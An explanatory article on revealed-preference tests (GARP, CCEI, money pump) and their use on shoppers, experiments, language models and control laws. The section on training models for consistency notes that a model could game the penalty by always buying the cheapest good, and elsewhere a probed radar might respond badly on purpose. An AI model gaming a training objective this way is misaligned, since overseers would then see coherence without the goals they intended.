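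More purchases can narrow the forecast. Suppose that on a fourth visit she pays 12 for (3,2) at prices (2,3). She could also afford (3,2) at the new shop. Any basket costing 5 there with more than three loaves would have cost less than 12 on the fourth visit, so buying one now would be inconsistent with choosing (3,2) then. If on a fifth visit she pays 12 for (2,3) at prices (3,2), the same reasoning rules out fewer than two loaves, and the forecast becomes 2 to 3 loaves. But a visit with 100 to spend at prices (1,1) would rule out nothing, because she couldn't afford the basket she bought then with 5.

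Varian bounded indifference curves, which join baskets of equal utility, in a similar way. Take the curve through (4,1). Every basket that would have cost less than 6 on the first visit lies below it. After three visits, the only baskets certain to lie on or above it are those with at least four loaves and one litre. The fourth visit adds more, because she chose (3,2) when (4,1) would have cost only 11. Any mixture of (3,2) and (4,1) is now at least as good as (4,1), since at any prices one of the two costs no more than the mixture, and buying the mixture would reveal it to be at least as good as that one. (This assumes convex preferences, which such a list can't refute.)

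Crawford and De Rock note that these bounds can be far apart when there are few observations, and that they meet as the observed budgets become dense. They also describe a method, developed by Richard Blundell and colleagues, for learning more from household surveys. Households surveyed at the same time face similar prices but have different incomes, so economists can estimate how purchases change with income at fixed prices. They can then work out what households would buy at the incomes where the comparison is most informative.

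Adams stresses in *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions* that forecasts for several new budgets have to be checked together. After the first three visits, GARP allows (3.5, 1.5) at the new shop, and it also allows (3, 2) at prices (2, 3) with 12 to spend. It doesn't allow both, because the first choice would mean she likes (3.5, 1.5) at least as much as (3, 2), which also costs 5 at the new shop, while the second would mean she strictly prefers (3, 2), since (3.5, 1.5) would have cost only 11.50. Adams uses integer programming to find forecasts that are jointly consistent, and applies the method to British household spending.

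### How easily could anyone pass?

Choices can violate GARP only if some of the budgets cross. Suppose a shopper's income rises so much faster than prices that each budget contains all the earlier ones. If she always spends everything, she can afford every earlier basket on each visit but never a later one. Her choices can't form a cycle of revealed preferences, so she would pass GARP even if she chose her baskets at random.

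In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding a test is by the probability that a shopper who picks at random from each budget line would fail it, which economists call the test's power. In the three-visit example, the third budget lies inside the other two, so only the first two visits can produce a contradiction. Their budget lines cross at (2,2), and her choices contradict each other only if she buys fewer than two loaves on the first visit and fewer than two litres of milk on the second. The first budget allows 0 to 6 loaves, so a random choice falls below two with probability ⅓, and the same is true of milk on the second visit. The power is therefore only 1/9, so a random shopper passes eight times out of nine.

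If utility maximisers always pass and random shoppers pass with probability a, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of maximising by 1/a. Here that factor is 9/8, so a pass is hardly any evidence. With twenty separate pairs of visits like this one, a random shopper would pass at most (8/9)²⁰ of the time, or about 9.5 per cent. A pass would then multiply the odds by more than ten.

These figures are calculated on the assumption that people who don't maximise a utility choose at random. Such people might in fact avoid the extreme baskets that random choice often produces, and so pass more easily. Crawford and De Rock describe a variant by James Andreoni and colleagues that draws baskets from the choices people actually made. Another measure by the same group, which doesn't require an assumption about how people would otherwise choose, is how much a passing shopper's budgets would have to be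 adjusted before a violation appeared. The test counts as sensitive if a small adjustment is enough.

Missing data can remove a test's power altogether. Varian showed in 1988 that if the observer is missing every price, or every quantity, for even one good, some values for the missing numbers will always make the data pass.

A high pass rate therefore says little until one knows how many random shoppers would also pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, combine the two in a measure of predictive success that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had derived from axioms:

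predictive success = pass rate − share of possible behaviour that would pass.

Economists usually estimate the second term as 1 minus Bronars's power. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain, a value near 1 means that most people pass a test that random shoppers would usually fail. A value near 0 means the test can't distinguish people from random shoppers, and a value near −1 means that people fail a test that almost any behaviour would pass. The three-visit test would have a predictive success of only 0.11 even if every shopper passed it, while the test with twenty pairs would score above 0.5 if only 60 per cent passed. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that using it can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

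### Testing more specific hypotheses

Economists often assume more about a utility than GARP requires, and many of these extra assumptions have their own tests. These tests rule out more behaviour, so passing one is usually stronger evidence than passing GARP, but failing one may count only against the extra assumption.

**Homothetic utility.** Preferences are homothetic if multiplying two baskets by the same number never changes which one the shopper prefers. On the third visit she bought (2,1) for 3 at prices (1,1). If her preferences are homothetic, she must like (3⅓, 1⅔) at least as much as any other basket that costs 5 at those prices, including (3,2). But on the fourth visit she paid 12 for (3,2) when (3⅓, 1⅔) would have cost 11⅔. These two purchases satisfy GARP, but no homothetic utility can rationalise them.

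Varian's general test uses the ratios pᵗ·xˢ / pᵗ·xᵗ, which compare the cost of visit s's basket at visit t's prices with what the shopper spent on visit t. A pair of visits violates GARP if neither ratio is above 1 and at least one is below 1. For homothetic utility, the product of the ratios round any loop of visits must be at least 1. For the third and fourth visits the product is 5/3 × 7/12 = 35/36, so this pair passes GARP but fails the homothetic test. A random shopper facing only the budgets of the first two visits fails GARP 11 per cent of the time and the homothetic test 28 per cent.

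Some assumptions sound restrictive but add nothing to the test. With homothetic preferences, spending on each good is a fixed proportion of income at given prices. Quasi-homothetic preferences require only that spending on each good be a straight-line function of income, which need not pass through zero. Crawford and De Rock report that the test for quasi-homothetic preferences is the same as GARP unless two visits have proportional prices.

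**Separable utility.** A study of food purchases that ignores everything else assumes that food is weakly separable: the shopper's ranking of food baskets doesn't depend on what else she has. Her utility then has the form v(w(y), z), where y is food, z is everything else and w scores the food baskets. Let q be food prices and r other prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand give the test as two sets of inequalities, with positive μᵗ and λᵗ:

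Wˢ ≤ Wᵗ + μᵗ qᵗ·(yˢ − yᵗ)

Vˢ ≤ Vᵗ + λᵗ rᵗ·(zˢ − zᵗ) + (λᵗ/μᵗ)(Wˢ − Wᵗ).

The first set consists of the Afriat inequalities for food alone. The second treats all food as one good, with quantity W and price 1/μ. The last term multiplies unknowns together, so linear programming can't solve the whole system. Varian suggested solving the first set for W and μ, then substituting them into the second. But the food inequalities have many solutions, and some make the second step fail when others would let it succeed, so this method rejects separability too often. An exact test using integer programming avoids this bias, though it can be very slow on large data sets.

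Suppose someone buys claims that pay out on heads or tails of a fair coin. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser has a concave utility of money v and chooses the payouts h on heads and k on tails to maximise ½v(h) + ½v(k). If the person buys some of both claims, the ratio of the slopes v′(h)/v′(k) must equal the price of the heads claim divided by the price of the tails claim.

Suppose the person buys (4,2) at prices (1,2), and later (5,1) at prices (2,3). The first purchase implies that v′(4) is half of v′(2). Under concavity, slopes never rise as payouts grow, so v′(5) is at most half of v′(1), but the second purchase requires v′(5) to be two-thirds of v′(1). The purchases are therefore inconsistent with risk-averse expected utility, even though they satisfy GARP, since (4,2) would have cost 14 on the second occasion, when the person spent 13. To apply the test, the observer must know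 what probabilities the person has in mind.

**Characteristics.** A shopper may care about what products contain rather than the products themselves. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) tests this idea on 2,282 households, using 23 characteristics that include sugar and sodium. The pass rate is 52.4 per cent, and allowing for habits raises it only to 54.7 per cent. Models based on the goods themselves have much higher pass rates. Adding unobserved product attributes to the characteristics model could raise its pass rate, but this would make the test easier without adding evidence for the theory.

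Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, prove that purchases from enough randomly sampled budgets will expose any given departure from a hypothesis with high probability. They assume that purchases change smoothly with prices and income, with a known limit on how fast. Any equally smooth rule that fits many observations must then be close to the shopper's true behaviour on average. So if that behaviour is far from anything the hypothesis allows, no rule the hypothesis allows will fit the observations.

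Gauthier and colleagues also simulated shoppers who buy four goods. Each starts from a Cobb–Douglas utility, under which she spends a fixed share of her income on each good, and they add a distortion of size ε that no utility could produce. They then count the purchases needed to reject each hypothesis 90 per cent of the time. Their fitted curves, read with natural logarithms, imply the following numbers at ε = 0.1:

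| Hypothesis | Purchases needed |
|---|---|
| Any utility (GARP) | about 40 |
| Weakly separable (necessary conditions only) | about 17 |
| Homothetic | about 11 |
| Expected utility | about 8 |

Prices in the simulation varied more than they usually do in real data, so a test on real data would probably need more purchases. Ten shopping trips could easily be too few to detect someone whose choices fit no utility.

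### Using consistency to predict

Varian's forecasts apply only to people who satisfy GARP exactly, and few people do over many choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use GARP to produce training data instead. They further trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose model for forecasting time series, on the choices of 50,000 artificial shoppers (keeping a fifth for validation). A program builds each shopper's history one basket at a time, without needing a specified utility. It draws a random basket that spends the whole budget, and redraws if the basket would create a GARP violation.

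The test data came from a laboratory experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP throughout. The model was given each person's first 35 choices and the prices that came next, and it predicted the baskets they would choose. The extra training reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual baskets by 31 per cent for the next choice, from 20.5 to 14.1, and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Random affordable baskets were about 30 away from the actual ones. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

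It is less clear that GARP is responsible for the improvement. The model could also learn simpler patterns from the artificial histories, such as that people spend their whole budget and buy less of a good when its price rises. Even random shoppers follow the second pattern on average. If they divide a budget of 100 randomly among three goods, with the same average share for each, they buy an average of 33.3/p units of a good with price p. Separating these effects would require training a second model on artificial shoppers who spend their whole budgets but violate GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev don't report such a comparison.

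*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) estimates a utility directly with an algorithm called PEARL. The user chooses a family of utilities, such as Cobb–Douglas functions or neural networks constrained to be increasing and concave. For each observed basket, PEARL finds the cheapest basket that is at least as good under the current utility. If it costs less than the shopper spent, the utility implies that she wasted the difference. PEARL repeatedly adjusts the utility to reduce the total waste. A constant utility does badly because it makes an empty basket as good as any other, so all her spending counts as waste.

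Grześkiewicz tested PEARL on simulated shoppers with Cobb–Douglas utilities. With two goods and 160 purchases, its typical error in predicting quantities was 0.009 with the neural network and 0.002 with the Cobb–Douglas family. The best of seven standard machine-learning methods had an error of 1.98. With random noise added to the purchases, the network's error was 0.24, against 1.86 for the best standard method. With five goods and noise, the network still did best, at 0.83, but the Cobb–Douglas version had an error of 2.66, worse than two of the standard methods.

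PEARL returns a single utility because the user's choice of family and the fitting procedure select one of the many that could fit. The chosen family suited these simulations because the shoppers had increasing, concave utilities. The reported errors are all for simulated shoppers, so they don't show how well the method would predict what real people buy.

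## What if choices are only nearly consistent?

A shopper who makes one inconsistent purchase in fifty fails GARP, and so does one who fills her basket at random. Economists distinguish between them by measuring the size of the violation, usually in money.

### The size of one contradiction

The Monday and Friday shopper shows how the measures work. She spent 9 on the basket (4,1) at prices (2,1) and 9 on the basket (1,4) at prices (1,2). Each time, the other basket would have cost only 6.

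Economists most often use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It shrinks every budget by the same factor e before comparing baskets. Basket xᵗ now counts as revealed preferred to xˢ only if

pᵗ·xˢ ≤ e pᵗ·xᵗ,

and as strictly revealed preferred only if the left side is smaller. As e falls, comparisons drop out. The CCEI is the largest e for which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (or the limit of such values, if there is no largest one). At e = 0.8 both of her budgets shrink to 7.2, which still exceeds 6, so her choices still contradict each other. At e = 2/3 they shrink to 6, neither preference is strict any longer, and GARP holds. Her CCEI is therefore 2/3. For a longer list, a computer can test GARP at e = ½, then at ¼ or ¾, and so on. Twenty such tests locate the index to within about one part in a million.

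Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what this number means. They prove that GARP holds at level e exactly when there is a continuous and strictly increasing utility under which the shopper could not, on any visit, have matched her basket's score for less than a fraction e of what she spent. For e = 2/3, one such utility is U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b), which gives both of her baskets a score of 6. On either day, two loaves and two litres would have cost 6 and scored 6, and no cheaper basket would have scored as much. No utility raises the fraction above 2/3 on both days, because whichever basket scores at least as high as the other, she could have bought it for 6 on the day she paid 9 for the other.

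Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, put a price on the contradiction in another way. They imagine a trader who buys each basket on the day she doesn't, for 6, and resells it to her at the price she paid, 9. The trader makes 6 out of the 18 that she spends, so her money pump index is 1/3. For a longer cycle, the index is

Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ·xᵏ,

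where both sums run once round the cycle. The trader is fictional, and the index doesn't depend on whether anyone could really exploit her.

In this example the share of spending the pump takes equals 1 minus the CCEI, because both halves of the contradiction are the same size. In general the two indices differ, since the CCEI breaks a cycle at its weakest link and the pump adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which the indices give almost opposite results. In one version the purchases cost 0.1, 0.1 and 1. On the first two visits, the next basket in the cycle would have cost exactly what the shopper spent. On the third visit she spent 1 when the first basket would have cost 0.01. Shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the two ties and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1 even though GARP fails. The pump would take 0.99 of the 1.20 she spent, or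 82.5 per cent.

Other indices combine the same comparisons differently. Varian's index gives each purchase its own e and uses the set of fractions closest to 1 that removes every violation. For the Monday and Friday shopper, shrinking one of the two budgets to just under 6 is enough. The Houtman–Maks index counts purchases rather than money. It is the largest number of purchases that satisfy GARP together, which here is one out of two. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) adds up the waste over all purchases, whereas the CCEI uses only the worst one. Polisson and Quah attribute the CCEI's popularity mainly to how easy it is to calculate.

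### Does a higher CCEI mean a more rational shopper?

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) disputes two ways in which many studies interpret the index (CCEI). They describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of her income, and they treat a consumer with a higher score as more rational.

Saying that someone wasted money requires a goal that she could have reached for less, but no utility fits all her choices. In Echenique's example, a shopper makes two purchases that cost 1 each, and her CCEI is 0.8. By buying each basket on the other day, she could have had the same goods for 1.30 instead of 2. That saving of 35 per cent is her money pump index, and nothing in the example corresponds to wasting a fifth of her income. Polisson and Quah's interpretation avoids the problem because it refers to single purchases. Every well-behaved utility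 implies that she overpaid by about 20 per cent or more on at least one purchase, and under some utility she never overpaid by more than that. Echenique recommends their wording, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

His more fundamental objection to ranking people is that a shopper with less stable preferences can get a better score. He imagines a shopper with two selves, each dividing its budget in fixed proportions. One self shops at prices (2,3,1,1) and buys only the first two goods. The other shops at prices (1,1,2,3) and buys only the last two. If each self splits its money equally between its two goods, the CCEI is 0.42. If each instead spends 90 per cent on the first of its two goods, the CCEI rises to 0.48, even though the shopper's preferences are less stable, as measured by the straight-line distance between the two selves' spending shares, which rises from 1 to 1.28.

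This reversal depends on how one measures distance. In both cases the two selves have no goods in common, so the absolute differences between their shares add up to 2. By that measure the two shoppers are equally unstable.

Echenique has another example that doesn't need a distance. Alice and Bob each have the same two selves and make ten purchases at the same prices. One of Alice's selves makes nine of her purchases, while Bob's selves take turns. Both get a CCEI of 0.8, because the index measures how severe the contradictions are, not how often they occur. Every contradictory pair also has the same money pump index, 0.3. But the Houtman–Maks index does separate them, because the observer has to drop only one of Alice's purchases to make her list consistent, and five of Bob's.

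The score also depends on the budgets. Echenique describes a shopper with two fixed selves who has a CCEI of about 0.2 under one pair of price lists. She satisfies GARP when the same prices are assigned to different goods. Shoppers choosing at random would fail GARP equally often in both cases, so the usual check on a test's power would not reveal the difference.

There is no natural threshold for a good score either. Varian once suggested 0.95, for "sentimental reasons". Laurens Cherchye and colleagues proposed a better benchmark in 2020, based on how often random choices from the same budgets would score as high. This gives a significance level, though a person can do much better than chance and still have no stable preferences. Paweł Dziewulski interprets the CCEI psychologically, as reflecting how different two baskets must be before a shopper can tell them apart. Echenique advises reporting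 several indices together. A difference in CCEI alone is weak evidence that one person is more rational than another, especially if they faced different prices.

### When the records contain errors

Choices may appear inconsistent because of errors in the data. Supermarket data, for instance, often record the shelf price when the shopper paid a different one. An index alone cannot distinguish such errors from inconsistent choices, and Dembo, in a job-market paper, shows that the Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks indices all lack basic statistical robustness and consistency properties. Some economists therefore model the errors explicitly.

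Echenique and colleagues turn the money pump into such a test. For two purchases, the pump is worth (p¹ − p²)·(x¹ − x²). Suppose the recorded prices p are the true prices q plus independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and the shopper maximises a utility at the true prices. Suppose also that she values an extra unit of money equally on both visits, so that λ¹ = λ² in the Afriat inequalities. Adding the two inequalities gives (q¹ − q²)·(x¹ − x²) ≤ 0, so the whole pump must come from the errors.

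In the Monday and Friday example, the pump is worth 6, and the errors' contribution to it has a standard deviation of 6σ. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects utility maximisation if 6 is more than 1.645 × 6σ, that is, if σ is below about 0.61. With true prices near 1 and 2, the records would have to be very inaccurate to account for her inconsistent choices.

The same team applied the test to 494 American households, using two years of food purchases from four supermarkets. Of these households, 396 violated GARP, but the money pump index was typically about 6 per cent, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. The test could not reject the hypothesis that these households were maximising a utility and the prices contained errors. This is limited support for utility maximisation, because the test uses an upper limit on what errors can explain and so rejects too rarely. The test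 also assumes that money was worth the same to a household throughout.

With 26 observations for each household, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues computed the index only for cycles of two, three or four purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) reanalyses the same 396 households and finds that most violations are in cycles of two or three purchases and that longer cycles add little information about severity.

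Krishnamurthy has a test for errors in the quantities, which works for lists of any length. In his application, a drone measures a radar's responses imperfectly, so even a radar that maximises a utility can appear to violate the Afriat inequalities. Write x̄ᵗ for the measured response, which is the true response xᵗ plus an error εᵗ. The detector loosens every inequality by the same amount T:

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ [pᵗ·(x̄ˢ − x̄ᵗ) + T].

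Let T* be the smallest T, zero or above, for which these inequalities have a solution. They are linear once T is fixed, so the observer can find T* by trying different values. Next, the observer simulates the measurement errors many times and for each simulation computes

M = the largest value of pᵗ·(εᵗ − εˢ) over all pairs of visits,

which is the most that the errors could have distorted any comparison in the misleading direction. If M exceeds T* in no more than 5 per cent of the simulations, the detector rejects utility maximisation.

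The detector rejects a true maximiser at most 5 per cent of the time. A maximiser's true responses satisfy the original inequalities, so its measured responses satisfy the loosened ones when T equals the actual value of M. T* therefore cannot exceed that value, and M is unusually large only 5 per cent of the time.

For the Monday and Friday shopper, T* is 3. If the errors in each quantity are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, M exceeds 3 in about 2 per cent of simulations, and the detector rejects. If the standard deviation is 0.5, M exceeds 3 in about 6 per cent of them, and the detector does not reject. The result depends on how accurately the observer knows the size of the errors.

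The 5 per cent guarantee also doesn't limit how often a radar that maximises nothing passes the test. To make such passes less likely, Krishnamurthy adjusts the drone's manoeuvres step by step towards those that expose such radars most often. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* that a radar whose operators know about the probing might respond badly on purpose.

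### How consistent are people?

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested schoolchildren and undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant received eleven lists of between three and seven bundles of crisps and fruit juice, and circled a favourite on each. The bundles on a list were all the whole-number combinations on one budget line. The experimenters then picked a list at random and gave the participant the bundle they had circled on it, so every choice might count.

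| Group | People | Choices involved in a violation, out of 11 | No violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The random choices in the last row follow the frequencies with which participants chose each bundle. Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than these random choices. The undergraduates were no more consistent than the eleven-year-olds, but Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a harder test might show a difference between the two groups.

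They had first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. These participants recognised the test and said afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most chose bundles at the ends of the budget lines because they knew this would satisfy GARP. Their scores therefore revealed little about how much they liked crisps or juice.

Lists of bundles limit how many choices an experimenter can collect. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) instead showed participants a budget line on a computer screen, where each point divided their wealth between two risky assets. This produced enough choices to study each person separately. A utility with two parameters described individuals well, although their attitudes to risk differed widely.

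A later experiment used the method on a large Dutch sample of 1,182 households, according to the blog post *Who is rational?* (2011). In each of 25 rounds, the computer drew a budget line at random and the participant divided tokens between a red and a blue account. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The working-paper version reports that this result controls for income, education and family structure, and that adding past income, risk tolerance and a personality test barely changes it. Richer, more educated and younger participants were more consistent, which matches the pattern Echenique and colleagues found in supermarket data.

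*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) casts doubt on whether the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. It compares scores from experiments with scores from supermarket purchases and finds no correlation between them, although scores from different experiments are moderately correlated. The result holds for other indices as well as the CCEI. The link with wealth may still be real, but a high score in the laboratory doesn't predict consistent choices in the supermarket.

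Perfect consistency is rare when the test is demanding. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided their wealth among three assets, each paying out in a different state of the world. Participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. As in the experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev used to test their forecasts, only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP throughout.

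Most of the violations were moderate. Dembo and colleagues also computed CCEI-type scores for more specific kinds of utility. Even when the utility had to favour assets that pay more in states participants knew were likelier, 68.2 per cent of people scored above 0.9. No one was perfectly consistent with expected utility under equal probabilities, and 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9 by that standard. Scores for basic consistency and for expected utility were very similar in an otherwise identical experiment where participants knew all three probabilities, so not knowing the odds didn't make people noticeably less consistent.

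### Testing language models

To test whether a language model chooses consistently, researchers must decide what counts as a budget and which answers to treat as one agent's. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests prompts that each state a role, an income and a set of prices, and ask the model to divide the income among the goods. Within a batch of prompts, the prices and income vary but the role stays the same. Andrews would test consistency only within a batch, because there is no reason to expect a model to show the same preferences when it plays a retired investor as when it plays a student buying groceries.

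Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Wen in which giving a model a persona such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. A model that scores well under one set of instructions therefore won't necessarily score well under another.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made sets of 25 budget decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Its choices were almost perfectly consistent, with an average CCEI above 0.997 in each domain, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. The model is now several generations old, and the test was fairly easy. It used only two goods, so by Rose's theorem any violation had to include a contradictory pair. Andrews notes that the number of budgets was also small.

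Moral questions have no prices, so Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, created artificial ones. He asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 to 5, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a linear constraint tied the five ratings together, so that a model could raise one rating only by changing others. Some of the "prices" were negative, because the best answer to a moral question need not be the highest one. Because the models often made arithmetic mistakes, Seror had them pick one of 100 randomly drawn sets of answers that met the constraint.

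No model had to satisfy GARP exactly, since its preferred answer might not be among the 100. Seror instead compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95 per cent of the random data sets. About two would do so by chance, so there is some evidence of stable preferences, but 32 models failed this modest test. The seven included a Llama model with only a billion parameters. Most models' estimated ideal answers were near the middle of the scale, which may reflect a habit of giving neutral answers as much as a moral view. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

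Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested consistency without using budgets. They asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between pairs of gambles, in 60,000 trials that varied the wording and the random seed. Because a model's answers can vary from one trial to the next, they tested how often it picked each gamble. By one definition, choices are transitive if, whenever a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. By another, they are transitive if the model could be drawing at random from a set of consistent rankings.

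Song and colleagues found only 11 clear violations, all in versions that Meta had tuned for conversation or for following instructions. But they pooled the two orders in which each pair of gambles could appear, so a model that always picked the first option would have chosen each gamble exactly half the time. That pattern violates neither definition, which means a low number of violations is compatible with having no preference among the gambles.

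Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested for such effects. They offered twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, small menus of investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit in which it produces text. Before producing a token, a model computes a score for every possible one, and a softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for the answers "A" and "B" and used the gap between them to measure how strongly the model preferred one option. For the others, they estimated this gap from repeated answers.

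The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. All were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an option within the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts usually left the ranking intact, and changed it only when a model was nearly indifferent. The models thus behaved as if they had a fairly stable ordering of the investments, but how strongly they preferred one to another depended partly on the layout of the question.

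A model can't reason in a single token, so these findings concern its immediate responses. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, which found that language models widely violated the expected-utility axioms, but substantially less when they used more tokens to reason.

### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using violations to train models as well as to test them. A program would generate budgets, collect a model's choices in a fixed role, compute their CCEI and add a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the training objective. Nobody would have to label the right answers. Afriat's theorem also guarantees that if the choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with maximising a utility.

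The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which is awkward for training. The CCEI changes smoothly, but it can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if the violation involves a tie. Andrews proves that random prices solve this problem. With probability 1, the CCEI equals 1 only if GARP holds, provided that the prices for each question are independent draws from continuous distributions, the income doesn't depend on them, and each answer depends only on its own question and spends the whole budget.

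Echenique's other objections still apply to the penalty, as Andrews accepts. A model could also learn to avoid the penalty by spending everything on whichever good was cheapest per unit. It would then satisfy GARP perfectly, much as the economists did in Oregon, while ignoring what the goods were for.

Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough, because the utility a model maximises "could be terrible". He cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Buchanan and Foster show that coherence is separate from the goals a model has. By further training an open model, they could set its attitude to risk with high precision, and a reckless investor can be as consistent as a cautious one. Andrews therefore intends the penalty to supplement training signals that affect what a model pursues.

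## When is a control law optimal for some cost?

A list of purchases shows only what a shopper did on particular days. An engineer usually knows an autopilot's whole control law, which gives the control for every state the aircraft could be in. Even so, a law that keeps the aircraft stable may not be optimal for any cost of the usual kind.

### From a cost to a control law

Let x be a list of numbers that say how far a system is from its target, such as a rocket's tilt and how fast the tilt is changing. Let u be the control, such as the sideways thrust. Near the target, many systems approximately follow the linear equation

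dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the system drifts when left alone, and B describes how the control moves it. In Kalman's design method, the quadratic cost of deviations and effort is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

where the integral runs from now on. (The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row.) Q must never make the first term negative, and R must make the second term positive whenever the control is not zero.

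To find the best law, suppose that the lowest cost achievable from state x is itself quadratic, xᵀPx. Bellman's equation then takes the form

0 = minᵤ [ xᵀQx + uᵀRu + 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) ].

The first two terms are the cost of the next instant, and the last is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. With the best control the two cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation,

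AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0,

which a computer can solve for P.

This method assumes that the designer knows which cost to minimise. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, report that many designers instead tried different choices of Q and R until the resulting behaviour looked good. These designers used the cost to tune the controller, with their own judgement as the real criterion.

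### Kalman's condition

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law and asked whether it minimises some quadratic cost of the kind above. He considered a system with a single control, so that B is a column b, and a law u = −kᵀx that brings the system back to its target.

His answer uses a quantity called the return difference. Cut the loop at the control and feed in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave passes through the system, and the control law turns the resulting motion into a returning wave. The return difference is the wave sent in minus the wave that comes back, per unit sent in:

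F(ω) = 1 + kᵀ(iωI − A)⁻¹b.

Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if |F(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency. He assumed that the control can steer the system into any state and that every part of the state eventually affects the control.

One direction follows from the Riccati equation. Write v for (iωI − A)⁻¹b, the motion that the wave produces. The equation rearranges to

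|F(ω)|² = 1 + v\*Qv / r,

where v\* is the row of complex conjugates of v and r is the weight on the control. The last term cannot be negative, so |F(ω)| is at least 1. For the other direction, if |F(ω)|² − 1 is never negative, it equals |hᵀv|² for some fixed list of numbers h, and Q = r·hhᵀ supplies a suitable cost.

Parts wear out, and engines deliver slightly more or less thrust than expected. Feedback divides the effect of these small changes by |F|. As Obermayer and Muckler put it, a law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effects of variations in the components.

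### A system with one state

With a single state, dx/dt = ax + bu and u = −kx, where b and k are positive. The gain k says how hard the control pushes back against a given deviation. The formula for K gives P = rk/b, and the Riccati equation then gives

q = r·k·(k − 2a/b).

Let a = b = 1. Without control, a deviation grows, but any gain k above 1 makes it shrink. For k = 3 the formula gives q/r = 3, so the law is optimal if squared deviations count three times as much as squared effort. For k = 1.5 it gives q/r = −0.75. This law also brings the system back to its target, but no cost of this form with q ≥ 0 makes it optimal.

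The totals for a system that starts at x = 1 explain why.

| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | q/r | \|F\| at frequency 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 | 2 |

A gain of 1.5 leaves more squared deviation than a gain of 2 and also uses more total effort, because the weaker control lets the deviation last so long. A gain of 3 uses as much effort as a gain of 1.5 but leaves only a quarter of the squared deviation, so someone who cares about accuracy could reasonably choose it. Someone who cares only about effort would choose k = 2, which brings the system back with the least effort.

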